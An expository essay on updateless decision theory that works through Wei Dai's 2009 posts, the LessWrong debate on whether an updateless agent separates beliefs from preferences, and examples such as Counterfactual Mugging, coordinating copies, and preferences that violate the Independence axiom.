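# Updateless decision theory and the separation of beliefs from preferences

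## Beliefs, preferences and the question about updateless agents

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed the first version in August 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. An agent that follows UDT acts on the policy that is best across all the worlds it cares about, including worlds that its observations rule out. A policy specifies what the agent would do in response to every possible input.

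Most accounts of rational choice give an agent both beliefs about how things are and preferences (or values) about how things should be. In October 2009 Dai suggested that an updateless agent need not have separate beliefs and preferences, or that its only beliefs are about mathematics. Other LessWrong contributors disagreed.

### An umbrella

Someone about to leave the house has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and she has not yet looked outside. The sky may be dark or clear, and it may rain or stay dry, which makes four combinations. Each combination is a possible world, a way everything relevant to the decision could turn out. She gives each world a weight, its probability, and the weights sum to one. Her weights before she observes anything are her prior.

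She also has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for her. Getting soaked scores 0, staying dry with her hands free scores 10, and carrying an umbrella scores 6 whatever the weather.

| World | Weight before looking | Weight after seeing a dark sky | Utility with umbrella | Utility without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark sky, rain | 0.24 | 0.60 | 6 | 0 |
| Dark sky, dry | 0.16 | 0.40 | 6 | 10 |
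| Clear sky, rain | 0.06 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Clear sky, dry | 0.54 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

An act's expected utility is the sum, over all the worlds, of each world's probability times the utility of the act's outcome there. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 6. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of (0.16 × 10) + (0.54 × 10) = 7, since the two rainy worlds contribute nothing, so she would leave it if she had to choose now.

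Then she looks out and sees a dark sky. She conditions, or updates, on this by dropping the two worlds with a clear sky and rescaling the remaining weights so that they sum to one. Those weights, 0.24 and 0.16, add up to 0.40, and dividing each by 0.40 gives 0.60 and 0.40. Leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.40 × 10 = 4 and taking it is still worth 6, so she takes it.

Her probability of rain has risen from 0.30 to 0.60, but her utilities have not changed, because getting soaked is as unpleasant to her after she has looked as it was before. This is a simple case of the ordinary division between beliefs and preferences, in which evidence changes how likely she thinks outcomes are but not how good she thinks they are.

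She could instead have compared whole policies before looking, using only the first column of weights. "Umbrella if dark, none if clear" scores (0.40 × 6) + (0.54 × 10) = 7.8. Never taking the umbrella scores 7, always taking it scores 6, and taking it only under a clear sky scores 5.2. She would then choose the best policy, look out, see a dark sky and take the umbrella, without ever replacing 0.30 with 0.60. In a problem this simple, updateless and ordinary reasoning recommend the same act, but someone watching her reason the updateless way might reasonably wonder where her belief that it will probably rain appears in that reasoning.

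### From preferences to numbers

The example started with numbers and derived a choice from them, but decision theorists often start with preferences and derive the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) takes an agent's preferences between options and gives conditions under which numbers can represent them, the first two being completeness and transitivity. Preferences are complete if the agent can compare any two options, and transitive if, whenever she finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A. For a finite set of options, these two conditions guarantee that some assignment of numbers ranks the options in her order of preference.

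Such numbers give only the order, so averaging them makes no sense. Raising the top number would leave the order unchanged but could reverse which average is higher. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure how much better one thing is than another. On this approach, the 6 for carrying an umbrella means that she is indifferent between carrying one for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of walking dry with free hands and a 40% chance of a soaking. The zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so doubling all her utilities and adding five would not change any of her choices.

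A representation theorem is a proof that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, then there are numbers such that she always prefers the option with the greater expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in the lotteries as given and derived the utilities. Leonard Savage later derived both from preferences among acts whose results are uncertain. Roughly, if you watched enough of someone's choices between bets on the weather, you could work out both how likely she thinks rain is and how much she minds it. The resulting probabilities and utilities fit her choices, but the theorem doesn't establish whether anything in her head corresponds to them.

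Theorists have also differed over what probabilities and utilities attach to. In Savage's theory, as *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* explains, probabilities attach to states and utilities to consequences, which he took to be distinct kinds of thing. Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), attached both to possible worlds. The change matters little technically, provided that anything an agent might care about can count as a consequence. But under Savage's arrangement one can tell a probability from a utility by what it is attached to (rain, or a wet coat). Once both attach to whole worlds, one needs another way to tell which represents belief.

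### Dai's question

In his October 2009 post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai asked why rational preferences should decompose into beliefs and values. It seemed obvious to him that they do, but much less obvious why they should. The question had practical importance for him because people treat beliefs as things that can be right or wrong, and values as less so or not at all. His example was Coherent Extrapolated Volition, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that works out what an ideal humanity would want. The AI would replace people's mistaken beliefs with correct ones but treat their values with much more respect. If the border between beliefs and values is arbitrary, so is the choice of which human attitudes the AI corrects.

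Since beliefs and values correspond roughly to probability and utility, Dai replaced the broad question with a narrower one by asking why expected utility maximisation approximates the way humans decide. He then split this into the questions of why preferences have this mathematical structure and why we represent the structure in this particular form.

The question about structure depends on an axiom called Independence. Every set of axioms from which theorists derive expected utility includes some form of it. An agent satisfies Independence if what she prefers in one possible world does not depend on what happens in the others. Suppose A and B are things that might happen in one world, and C and D are things that might happen in another. If she prefers A together with C to B together with C, she must also prefer A together with D to B together with D. Without Independence, she could not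 score each world by itself and then take a weighted average, as the woman with the umbrella did.

The phrase "in another world" is easy to overlook. One commenter offered, as a possible counterexample, a person who wants a Nintendo if he is getting a Nintendo game and a PlayStation if he is getting a PlayStation game. Dai answered that the console and the game are in the same world, where the value of one may depend on the other to any degree. Independence concerns outcomes in different worlds, such as getting an apple if a coin lands heads and an orange if it lands tails.

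Human preferences seemed to Dai to satisfy Independence at least approximately, but he did not know why. He set aside uncertainty about who or where one is in the world, where he thought Independence definitely does not apply. Yudkowsky had argued that people who violated Independence would become money pumps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard money-pump argument, which defends transitivity. Someone who ranks B at least as high as A, C at least as high as B, and A strictly above C will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay to get A back, so she ends up with A again but less money. Dai objected that this kind of pump requires circular preferences, and an agent can violate Independence without having them.

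The question about form takes the structure for granted. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, had pointed out that if a probability function and a utility function can represent someone's preferences, then two probability functions can too, and one can mix these until it is no longer clear which represents beliefs. A commenter gave a similar example. An agent who likes bananas twice as much as apples will be indifferent between an apple and a 50% chance of a banana. She would also be indifferent if she put the chance at 20% and liked bananas five times as much as apples. The commenter conceded that the change might cause inconsistencies elsewhere in her choices, but within this choice a change in the probability can be offset by a change in the utility.

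Dai wondered whether the human way of dividing preferences might be an accident of evolution, absent from some other rational minds. He thought nobody understood the matter well enough to rule this out, but he did not claim that it was true or even likely. One reader objected that how we represent an agent is a matter of interpretation and does not change its behaviour. Dai replied that under Yudkowsky's proposal the choice of representation does affect what happens, and that if it should not, this looks like an argument against the proposal.

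### The exchange in the comments

Another commenter doubted that a mind without separate beliefs and values was a coherent idea. In normal usage, calling something a mind already implies that its beliefs and values are distinct. On LessWrong the word also implied sensors, actuators and some actual optimisation toward the values. The commenter suggested that a mind without this separation might simply be a "thing".

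One way to answer is to look for very simple minds. A user called SforSingularity proposed amoebas and Roomba vacuum cleaners; a Roomba keeps running its wheels while somebody holds it off the floor. Elsewhere under the post, a commenter suggested an even simpler system, a weight on a damped spring. The force in the spring is the system's only sign that the weight is out of place, and the same force pushes the weight back, so anything one called the spring's belief would also have to be called its value. These are fair examples of things that don't separate beliefs from values, but they lack the separation because they are so simple, so they give no evidence about whether a sophisticated agent could lack it.

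Dai's reply went to the opposite extreme. He wrote that an agent using UDT does not necessarily have the separation, yet still has preferences and makes decisions. He then qualified this by saying that such an agent has beliefs about mathematical facts but none about empirical ones. UDT describes a possible world as a computer program, so what would happen there if the agent acted in some way is a mathematical question about how the program runs. Dai added that the post had mainly concerned empirical beliefs.

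The qualification changes the claim substantially. An agent with mathematical beliefs and preferences still separates the two in a sense, but its beliefs no longer include anything empirical. A user called timtyler questioned this point, asking what the agent's representation of empirical information was, if not beliefs. In another comment, timtyler said that UDT, like most decision theories, has a utility function, which represents the preferences.

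Nesov's reply was the most consequential. He wrote that Dai's claim was not quite true, because "state of knowledge corresponds to beliefs". In his view, the values do not update, and in an expected utility maximiser the part that does not update includes both the prior and the utility function. He thought it misleading to equate belief with the prior and forget about the knowledge, meaning the event the agent has observed.

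In the umbrella table, the belief under Nesov's proposal is "the sky is dark", the fact that the woman learns when she looks out. He counts the first column of weights and the utilities as value because neither changes. The second column of weights can be calculated from the belief and the prior, but an updateless agent doesn't need to calculate it.

Dai accepted most of this. He agreed that one can interpret UDT as separating beliefs from values in its own way. But he wrote that its dividing line looks very different from the one humans draw, which seems closer to the line between probability and utility.

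In the same thread, SforSingularity asked for an example of an updateless agent that does not separate beliefs from preferences. Dai gave one with three boxes of fruit, in which the agent's preferences about two worlds cannot come from scoring each world on its own. Another commenter, SilasBarta, objected that an agent whose reasoning is the same whichever universe it is in would have to compute over infinitely many universes, so UDT was bound to fail as a model of limited beings. This objection is serious for anyone who hopes to build such an agent or find one in nature, but it has less force against Dai's original point, which needed only a conceivable agent that decides without the usual separation.

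### Three questions in one exchange

The question of whether updateless decision theory separates beliefs from values can mean several things, and Dai and Nesov ended close to agreement partly by shifting from one meaning to another.

The question can be about whether the part of the agent that stays fixed must split into a probability for each world and a utility for each outcome. Dai's fruit boxes and Nesov's observation about mixing two functions bear on this. Nesov's reply about knowledge does not, because accepting his claim that observations are the beliefs doesn't settle whether the fixed part is a prior with a utility function or a single ranking of everything that might happen across all the worlds.

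The question can also be whether the agent has empirical beliefs at all, and the answer depends largely on what counts as a belief. If a belief is whatever varies with the evidence and guides the agent's behaviour, then an updateless agent that has seen a dark sky has one, as Nesov argued. It is harder to say that the agent has beliefs if a belief is a degree of confidence that something is true. The observation that the sky is dark gives a particular confidence in rain only when combined with the prior, and the updateless agent never has to combine them.

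Finally, Dai asks whether the agent divides beliefs from preferences where humans do. An agent might have empirical beliefs, and a prior neatly separated from its utility function, and still draw the line somewhere unfamiliar. Most people would say the woman believed rain was 30% likely before she looked out and 60% likely afterwards, and would count both figures as beliefs. On Nesov's reading of UDT, the 30% is part of her preferences, along with how much she dislikes getting wet.

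## How an updateless agent chooses

The woman with the umbrella compared policies by adding up utilities weighted by probability. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes an algorithm that starts at an earlier step, with computer programs and preferences about how they run. How the algorithm gets from those programs to a decision determines which parts of it count as beliefs.

### Outputs and their consequences

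Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and a string of bits, X, that holds all the AI's memories and sensory data. It must choose another string of bits, Y, as its output. "Run S" would be useless advice, because the aim is to work out what S should be.

Dai first considers what difference it would make to a program if S returned Y on input X instead of some other string Z. Programs here are purely mathematical objects, whether or not any machine runs them. Suppose a program contains a line that calls S with input X and uses the result. The program may continue differently depending on whether S returns Y or Z, and someone who knows its text can trace the difference line by line. Dai calls these differences the computational consequences of Y.

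A program can also depend on the choice without containing S. It might call a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S for the same input, or just the first bit of that output. Changing the output of S would then change how that program runs, which Dai calls a logical consequence. Logical consequences include the behaviour of any reliable predictor of S, since its predictions have to vary with what S would do.

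To apply this to ordinary decisions, Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. (If no program could compute the universe, he treats it as a mathematical object with S embedded in it.) A possible universe described this way is a world program, and everything that happens when it runs is its execution history. Someone who wants her coat to stay dry wants the world program to have an execution history in which it does. Dai regarded translating people's preferences faithfully into preferences about programs as a major open problem, and his algorithm assumes that this has already been done.

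### The sum that UDT1 maximises

An agent is usually unsure which program describes its universe, so Dai gives it preferences about all the candidates together. The programmers write into S a list of the world programs the agent cares about, P1, P2, P3 and so on. They also write in a utility function, U, which assigns a number to a whole vector of execution histories, <E1, E2, E3, …>, where E1 is a history of P1, E2 of P2, and so on.

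The umbrella example would have four world programs, one for each row of its table. In one vector, she would be soaked in the first program, dry with her hands free in the second, and carrying an umbrella in the other two. U assigns a single number to the whole vector.

The agent still needs to know which vector of histories would result from each output. It may be unable to work this out, because a world program can be too long to run through or can contain a predictor that is hard to analyze. Dai assumes the agent has a subroutine, which he calls its mathematical intuition, that estimates how the programs would run. For each possible output Y, the subroutine gives a probability distribution P_Y over these vectors.

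UDT1 then does the following when it receives X. It takes each possible output in turn and gets the probability of every vector from its mathematical intuition. It multiplies each probability by the utility of that vector and adds up the results. Finally it returns the output with the highest total. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, a short formal restatement of Dai's posts, writes this total as

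EU_X(Y) = the sum, over all vectors E, of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where M is the mathematical intuition and M(X, Y, E) is the same probability that Dai writes as P_Y(E). For any given input and output, these probabilities sum to one.

M(X, Y, E) is the probability that P1 would run as E1, P2 as E2, and so on for every program at once, if the algorithm returned Y on input X. It is not the probability that a particular world is the real one. An agent with enough computing power to run all its world programs to completion would be certain which vector E followed from each output, but it could still be uncertain which of the programs it was living in.

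Dai treated parts of this design as provisional. He used expected utility as a placeholder for the right method of handling uncertainty about mathematics, and he described a brute-force search over outputs only because it was simple to explain.

The agent never conditions on X, but in some problems it can ignore a world program that never calls S with input X and does not depend logically on what S would return for X. Such a program adds the same amount to the total for every output, so leaving it out cannot change which output has the highest total.

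Both clear-sky worlds in the umbrella example meet this test when the input is "dark sky". Using her original weights, the dark-sky worlds contribute (0.24 × 6) + (0.16 × 6) = 2.4 to the total for taking the umbrella and 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 to the total for leaving it. Conditioning on the dark sky divided both figures by 0.40, giving 6 and 4, so taking the umbrella has the higher total either way. As Dai put it, there is "no need" to set the other programs' probabilities to zero and renormalise.

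### Counterfactual Mugging

The two methods give different answers when a world that the observation rules out still depends on what the agent does. Dai's first worked example, Counterfactual Mugging, is such a problem. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts choices very well, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the AI for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the AI $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the AI would have paid the $100 after heads. The AI knows these rules. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money.

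Dai models this with a short program that takes the coin's result as its argument, so in effect there are two world programs. The AI starts each with a balance of $100. The heads program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". The tails program calls Omega_Predict, which estimates what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the estimate is "give $100". The AI's utility is half its final balance after heads plus half its final balance after tails. With a perfect predictor, the results are as follows.

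| Output on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

UDT1 pays. It must consider the tails program even though the coin landed heads, because the output of Omega_Predict depends logically on what S returns for "heads".

An agent that has conditioned on heads drops the tails program and gives the heads program a weight of one. It refuses to pay, because paying would leave it with $0 instead of $100. Before the flip, it would have chosen the policy of paying, which has an expected balance of $5,050, compared with $100 for refusing. This agent and the updateless agent can agree about every detail of the game, and they differ only in whether they still count the tails program once the coin has landed heads.

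By the time Omega asks for the $100, the AI knows it will not get the $10,000, so paying is a loss in that situation. *UDT1.01*, the opening post of a series on turning UDT into a workable algorithm, defends paying on the ground that a losing move in one situation can belong to the policy that does best overall. Its version has smaller stakes, with $10 to pay and $100 to win. A policy of paying gains $45 on average, which is half of $100 minus half of $10. Because that average covers both results of the coin, the argument will not persuade someone who thinks that only the actual result matters.

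Omega does not have to be perfect. Dai required only that paying should make a favourable prediction more likely by a large enough margin, and one can work out the margin from his program. Let p be the probability of a favourable prediction if S pays, and q the probability if S refuses. Paying is then worth

½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000p) = 50 + 5,000p

and refusing is worth

½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000q) = 100 + 5,000q.

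Paying is better whenever p exceeds q by more than 0.01, so Omega would only need to predict slightly better than chance. If Omega's prediction were unrelated to S, p and q would be equal and UDT1 would keep its $100.

In everyday speech, the AI believes both that tails has a 50% chance and that Omega has some chance of predicting correctly, but UDT1 stores these probabilities in different places. The mathematical intuition supplies p and q, which are estimates of how Omega_Predict will run. The programmer wrote the two probabilities of 1/2 for the coin into the utility function, alongside the balances, so the mathematical intuition doesn't include everything we would ordinarily call the AI's beliefs.

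### The fault in UDT1

UDT1 looks for the best output for the input it has received. In discussing examples, however, Dai had often described it as finding the best function from all inputs to outputs and then applying it to the current input. He pointed out the discrepancy in a February 2010 post, "Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy". He had assumed that choosing each output well would produce the best overall function, since UDT1 accounts for the logical correlations between different instances of itself, but then he found an apparent counterexample.

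Omega makes a copy of an agent and numbers the two copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and has to choose A or B without communicating with the other. If they choose different letters, each gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The copies have the same preferences and want their total winnings to be as high as possible.

| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
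| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

A single world program describes this game, and it calls S twice, once with the input "1" and once with the input "2". Suppose copy 1 thinks that copy 2 will match its choice with probability r, whichever letter it picks. Choosing either letter is then worth 20 × (1 − r). Copy 2 reasons the same way and finds the same tie. If S breaks ties alphabetically, both copies choose A and get nothing. Noticing that they reason alike does not help them, because they need to choose different letters and UDT1 gives them no way to decide which copy should choose which.

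UDT1 would succeed here if its mathematical intuition already predicted that copy 1 would choose A and copy 2 would choose B. Copy 1 would then expect $20 from choosing A and nothing from choosing B, copy 2 would expect the reverse, and both predictions would come true. But whoever supplied that intuition would have solved the coordination problem for the agent. An intuition that predicted the opposite assignment would work just as well, and UDT1 provides no reason to prefer either.

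Choosing outputs separately can also give an agent a worse result than it could have had, even when there is no tie. Suppose someone flips a fair coin, shows it to the agent and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets the amount it picks only if it would have picked the same amount after the other result. Picking $20 after either result is best. But suppose that, on seeing heads, the agent's mathematical intuition gives probability q to its picking $10 after tails, whatever it picks now. Picking $10 then looks better to the agent if 10q is greater than 20 × (1 − q), which is true when q is above two-thirds. If the agent would also give probability q to its picking $10 after heads when it sees tails, it will pick $10 after either result, as it predicted.

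*UDT1.01* describes the problem as a game whose players are the versions of an agent that see different things, all with the same utility function. The players are in a Nash equilibrium if none of them can do better by changing only its own move. In the coin game, always picking $10 is an equilibrium, because a version that switched to $20 on its own would get nothing. Always picking $20 is also an equilibrium and pays twice as much. UDT1 changes one player's move at a time, so it can get stuck in the worse equilibrium.

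### Choosing a whole policy

Dai's repair, UDT1.1, makes the agent compare complete policies. Before looking at its input, the agent works out what would happen in the world programs under each policy it might be following, and picks the best policy. It then looks at the input and produces the output that the policy prescribes.

McAllister writes a policy as a function f. The mathematical intuition no longer takes an input and an output as separate arguments. M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would have the histories in E if the algorithm implemented f. The expected utility of a policy is

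EU(f) = the sum, over all vectors E, of M(f, E) × U(E)

and f∗ is the policy for which this is highest. On receiving X, the agent returns f∗(X). Nothing in the calculation of f∗ depends on the input, so an agent that remembers f∗ never has to calculate another expected utility.

The two copies now compare four policies, with totals of 0, 20, 20 and 0. The best two are still tied, and an alphabetical rule picks "A if 1, B if 2". Both copies pick this policy because neither has used its number yet, so they are doing exactly the same calculation. Each then looks up its own number in the policy, and copy 1 chooses A while copy 2 chooses B. Under UDT1 the alphabetical rule made both copies choose A, but it works here because it breaks a tie between joint plans.

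UDT1.1 also pays in Counterfactual Mugging. Since S faces a decision on only one input there, choosing the best output and choosing the best policy give the same result. The two methods can differ when the value of an output on one input depends on the outputs for others. *UDT1.01* gives the example of an Omega that looks at what an agent would do in four situations, with two actions available in each. Omega could assign any payoff to each of the sixteen combinations, so the agent may be unable to tell what to do in one situation without deciding about the other three.

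This means that running UDT1.1 takes an enormous amount of computation. *UDT1.01* describes an agent that receives a series of observations and acts at every step, so its policy must specify an action for every sequence of observations it might have received so far. With two possible observations, two possible actions and ten steps, there are 1,023 such sequences and 2 to the power of 1,023 policies, a number with 308 digits. UDT1.1 therefore defines the best policy without giving a practical way to find it, but a definition is enough for asking where such an agent's beliefs and preferences are.

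### What the agent starts with and what it works out

| Ingredient | In Counterfactual Mugging | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| World programs | The heads program and the tails program | The code |
| Utility function | Half the heads balance plus half the tails balance | The code |
| Mathematical intuition | The subroutine that estimates how the programs will run | The code |
| Probabilities of histories | How likely a favourable prediction is under each policy | Calculation |
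| Best policy | Pay on "heads", since 5,050 is more than 100 | Calculation |
| Input | "heads" | Memory and sensors |

According to McAllister, specifying a UDT1.1 agent also requires listing its possible inputs, outputs and policies, and the possible histories of each world program. These lists need to be accurate only given the information available to the algorithm or its writers. McAllister adds that the mathematical intuition needs only enough information about the world programs to estimate how the agent's responses would affect their histories. It need not have complete access to their source code, although he believes Dai generally supposed it did.

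The input is the only item in the table that the agent learns from the world while it is running. In UDT1.1, the agent uses it to find which entry of the policy to carry out, not to judge which policy is best. *UDT1.01* states that "Observations are for locating yourself". An agent that has seen heads and an agent that has seen tails can therefore run the same code, make the same calculations with the same probabilities, and still act differently.

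### One utility function over all worlds, or a prior

Dai's 2009 design is the general form of UDT, in which U scores vectors of histories and can depend on them in any way. It requires only the probabilities that the mathematical intuition assigns to histories, not a probability for each world program.

More recent descriptions usually start from a prior. *UDT1.01* summarises UDT1.1 as picking the policy with the highest expected utility under that prior. In its formal set-up, the utility function scores each complete history on its own, and a separate function gives the probability of each new observation, given the agent's policy and what it has observed so far. This version therefore separates probability from utility from the start.

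The prior-based form is a special case of the general form. Suppose that the agent's preferences satisfy Independence across world programs, so that U splits into one term for each program:

U(E) = p1 × u(E1) + p2 × u(E2) + …

Here p1, p2 and so on are weights that sum to one, and u is an ordinary utility function on single histories. Because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, EU(f) is also a weighted sum, equal to p1 times the expected utility of P1 under policy f, plus p2 times that of P2, and so on. The weights can then serve as the agent's prior. Dai's version of Counterfactual Mugging has this structure, with two weights of one half, so it is easy to overlook that his algorithm does not require it.

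Suppose instead that an AI's utility is the lower of its two final balances. Paying leaves it with $0 in one program and $10,100 in the other, for a utility of 0. Refusing leaves it with $100 in both, for a utility of 100, so it refuses. It has not conditioned on heads, and it would also refuse before the flip. How much it values an extra dollar after heads depends on its balance after tails, and its code contains no probability of heads. Both this AI and Dai's are updateless agents in the general form, but only Dai's has something that looks like a belief about the coin.

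In the prior-based form, much of what the agent knows about its surroundings is in the prior. *UDT1.01* criticizes UDT1.1 for depending on an enormous amount of information about the environment, which the person stating the problem includes from the start without explaining where it came from. An ordinary agent would have to learn most of this by observation. If having beliefs means having information about the world, the prior is an obvious candidate for the agent's beliefs, even though it never changes.

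But the probability of an observation can depend on the agent's policy. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would cost its owner $10,000. Omega sends the owner a letter if exactly one of these is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond to the letter by sending Omega $100. *UDT1.01* uses this problem, called XOR Blackmail, to show why an updateless agent sometimes refuses to pay. An owner whose policy is to pay gets the letter when there are no termites (99% of the time) and loses $199 on average. An owner whose policy is to refuse gets it only when there are termites (1% of the time) and loses $100 on average. The prior contains the 1% chance of termites and Omega's rule for sending letters, and the agent has to calculate the probability of getting a letter separately for each policy.

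People who ask whether an updateless agent separates beliefs from preferences often have different forms of UDT in mind. The general form allows an agent's preferences to split into a prior and a utility function but does not require it, and Dai's original claim fits this form. Nesov's reply concerned an agent that already had both. Timtyler's point that UDT has a utility function is true of either form, but in the general form that function may also contain the weights that other theories would treat as probabilities, so having one does not show that the agent's preferences are separate from its beliefs. Someone who takes UDT to mean choosing the policy that is best according to one's prior will find Dai's claim puzzling, because an agent without a prior could not follow that theory at all.

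## Preferences that do not treat each world separately

An AI whose utility is the lower of its two final balances has no probability for heads, because no part of its utility function concerns the heads program alone. Dai's AI adds half of one balance to half of the other, so its utility function does have such a part. Economists call preferences like those of Dai's AI additively separable. A preference over several worlds is additively separable if some utility function that represents it has the form

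U(E1, E2, …) = v1(E1) + v2(E2) + …

where v1 depends only on what happens in the first world, v2 only on what happens in the second, and so on. The terms can be quite unlike one another. Whether one can split each of them into a weight times a shared utility is a further matter.

An agent with a utility function of this form always satisfies Independence. Suppose she compares A with B in the first world while C happens in the second. The totals are v1(A) + v2(C) and v1(B) + v2(C). Both include v2(C), so her preference depends only on v1(A) and v1(B), and replacing C with D does not change it.

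Deriving a sum from Independence is harder. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that an additively separable utility function represents an agent's preferences if they meet certain conditions. The outcomes in each world must vary smoothly, as amounts of money do, and at least three worlds must matter to her. Her preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means that if she strictly prefers one possibility to another, small enough changes in their outcomes don't reverse that preference. Independence must also hold for every group of worlds, so that her ranking of possibilities within the group never depends on what happens outside it. If only two worlds matter to her, the proof needs an extra condition.

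Debreu's theorem applies to preferences between vectors of histories that are certain. UDT also averages U over vectors when the agent is unsure how the programs will run, and this makes separability a stronger requirement. Suppose an agent gets either 1 or 2 units of some good in each of two worlds, and its utility is the product of the two amounts. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing how the agent ranks vectors that are certain, so that ranking satisfies Independence. But the agent prefers an even chance of <1, 1> or <2, 2>, which averages 2.5, to an even chance of <1, 2> or <2, 1>, which averages 2. If U itself were a sum, the agent would not care which histories of different programs occurred together, and it would be indifferent between these gambles because both give each world an even chance of 1 or 2 units.

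An agent that violates Independence can still have a utility function. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 LessWrong post by Ihor, points out that the other standard axioms are enough to assign every option a number. Without Independence, though, that number need not be a weighted average of how good the outcome is in each world.

### Three boxes of fruit

Dai gave his example of such an agent in the comments under *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*. You may take one of three boxes. Two are transparent and free, one containing an apple and the other an orange. The third is opaque, costs a penny, and contains an apple or an orange, depending on how a coin landed.

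Someone who values each fruit the same however the coin landed has no reason to take the opaque box. Suppose an apple is worth a to her, an orange is worth o, and she thinks the box contains an apple with probability p. The box is then worth pa + (1 − p)o, minus the penny it costs. An average of a and o cannot be more than the larger of them, and she could take the better fruit for free.

An updateless agent can want the opaque box. Let P1 be the world program in which the coin flip results in an apple in the box, and P2 the one in which it results in an orange. Dai gave no numbers, but these utilities would produce that preference.

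| Fruit in P1 | Fruit in P2 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Apple | 1 |
| Orange | Orange | 1 |
| Apple | Orange | 1.5 |
| Orange | Apple | 1.5 |

Taking a transparent box gives the agent the same fruit in both programs, for a utility of 1. The opaque box gives it an apple in P1 and an orange in P2. If the penny takes 0.01 off the total, the opaque box is worth 1.49, so the agent pays the penny.

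No sum of the form v1 + v2 can produce this table. If one did, the two mixed pairs would add up to

v1(apple) + v2(orange) + v1(orange) + v2(apple)

and the two plain pairs would add up to the same four terms in a different order. But the mixed pairs in the table add up to 3 and the plain pairs to 2. Choosing different numbers for the same ranking would not help, because the ranking itself violates Independence. If there is an orange in P2, the agent would rather have an apple in P1, and if there is an apple in P2, it would rather have an orange in P1.

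The agent eats one piece of fruit whatever happens, and it wants the fruit to differ between worlds. Some readers took this for an ordinary taste for variety. A person who ate an apple yesterday may well want an orange today, but that preference does not violate Independence, because both fruits are in the same world, like the games console and its game. Dai excluded this interpretation by supposing that the universe ends as soon as the agent has eaten the fruit.

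Another reader suggested flipping the penny to choose between the free boxes, which would save the cost of the opaque one. This is good advice, but an agent already violates Independence if it would rather flip a coin than take either fruit, regardless of which fruit it assigns to heads.

Dai concluded that an agent choosing this way has no belief about which of the two programs is the real world. The table contains no such belief, but it doesn't rule one out. Some theories weaken Independence and still give the agent probabilities. One of them, which *On The Independence Axiom* credits to Chew, Epstein and Segal, lets the value of a gamble depend on products of probabilities. Suppose the agent gives P1 a probability of 1/2 and values any gamble on fruit at 1 + 2q(1 − q), where q is its overall chance of an apple. The plain pairs then score 1 and the mixed pairs 1.5, as in the table. But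 a probability of 1/4 for P1 fits equally well if the agent values gambles at 1 + (8/3)q(1 − q). An agent with these preferences might have a belief about the coin, but nobody could work it out from the table, and UDT could choose the box without it.

### Dai's correction

Elsewhere in the thread, Dai noticed that his example was technically wrong. He had assumed that a fruit's value does not depend on how the coin landed, but Independence does not require this. Suppose the agent's utility is the sum of these terms.

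| | Term for P1 | Term for P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 0 |
| Orange | 0 | 1 |

The plain pairs now score 1 each. An apple in P1 with an orange in P2 scores 2, and the reverse scores 0. This agent would pay a penny for the opaque box, even though it scores each pair with a simple sum. Economists call such utility state-dependent. It is odd for a preference between fruits to depend on a coin flip, but most people would let the weather affect whether they prefer hot soup or ice cream.

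The same agent would refuse an opaque box with the fruits the other way round, even if it were free. Dai therefore weakened his claim to say that Independence forbids preferring both kinds of opaque box to the transparent ones. This follows from the addition above, because if each mixed pair beat both plain pairs, the mixed pairs would have a larger total than the plain pairs. Seeing an agent pay for one kind of opaque box would not be enough to show that it had violated Independence. An observer would also have to offer it the other kind.

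### A fair chance for each child

Economists discussed preferences of this kind long before UDT. John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. He assumed that individuals and society all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to applying Independence to society's preferences.

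Diamond imagined two people and two equally likely states of the world. Under one policy, the first person gets a utility of 1 and the second gets 0 in both states. Under the other, the first person gets the 1 in one state and the second person gets it in the other. If society does not mind who gets the 1, Independence implies that it is indifferent between the policies, because they are identical in one state and equally good in the other. Diamond thought the second policy was better because it gives both people a chance.

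In 1989, Mark Machina gave a version of this example in which a mother has one treat that she cannot divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. The fruit table describes her preferences if we replace "apple" with "Abigail" and "orange" with "Benjamin". She likes the coin toss whichever child is assigned to heads, so state-dependent utility cannot explain her choice, though it could explain a single purchase of an opaque box.

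Unlike Dai's fruit agent, which has no reason for its preference, the mother has a familiar reason, fairness. Her case is therefore better evidence that a sensible person could have preferences like these, but defenders of Independence can also use fairness in their reply.

### Putting the coin into the outcome

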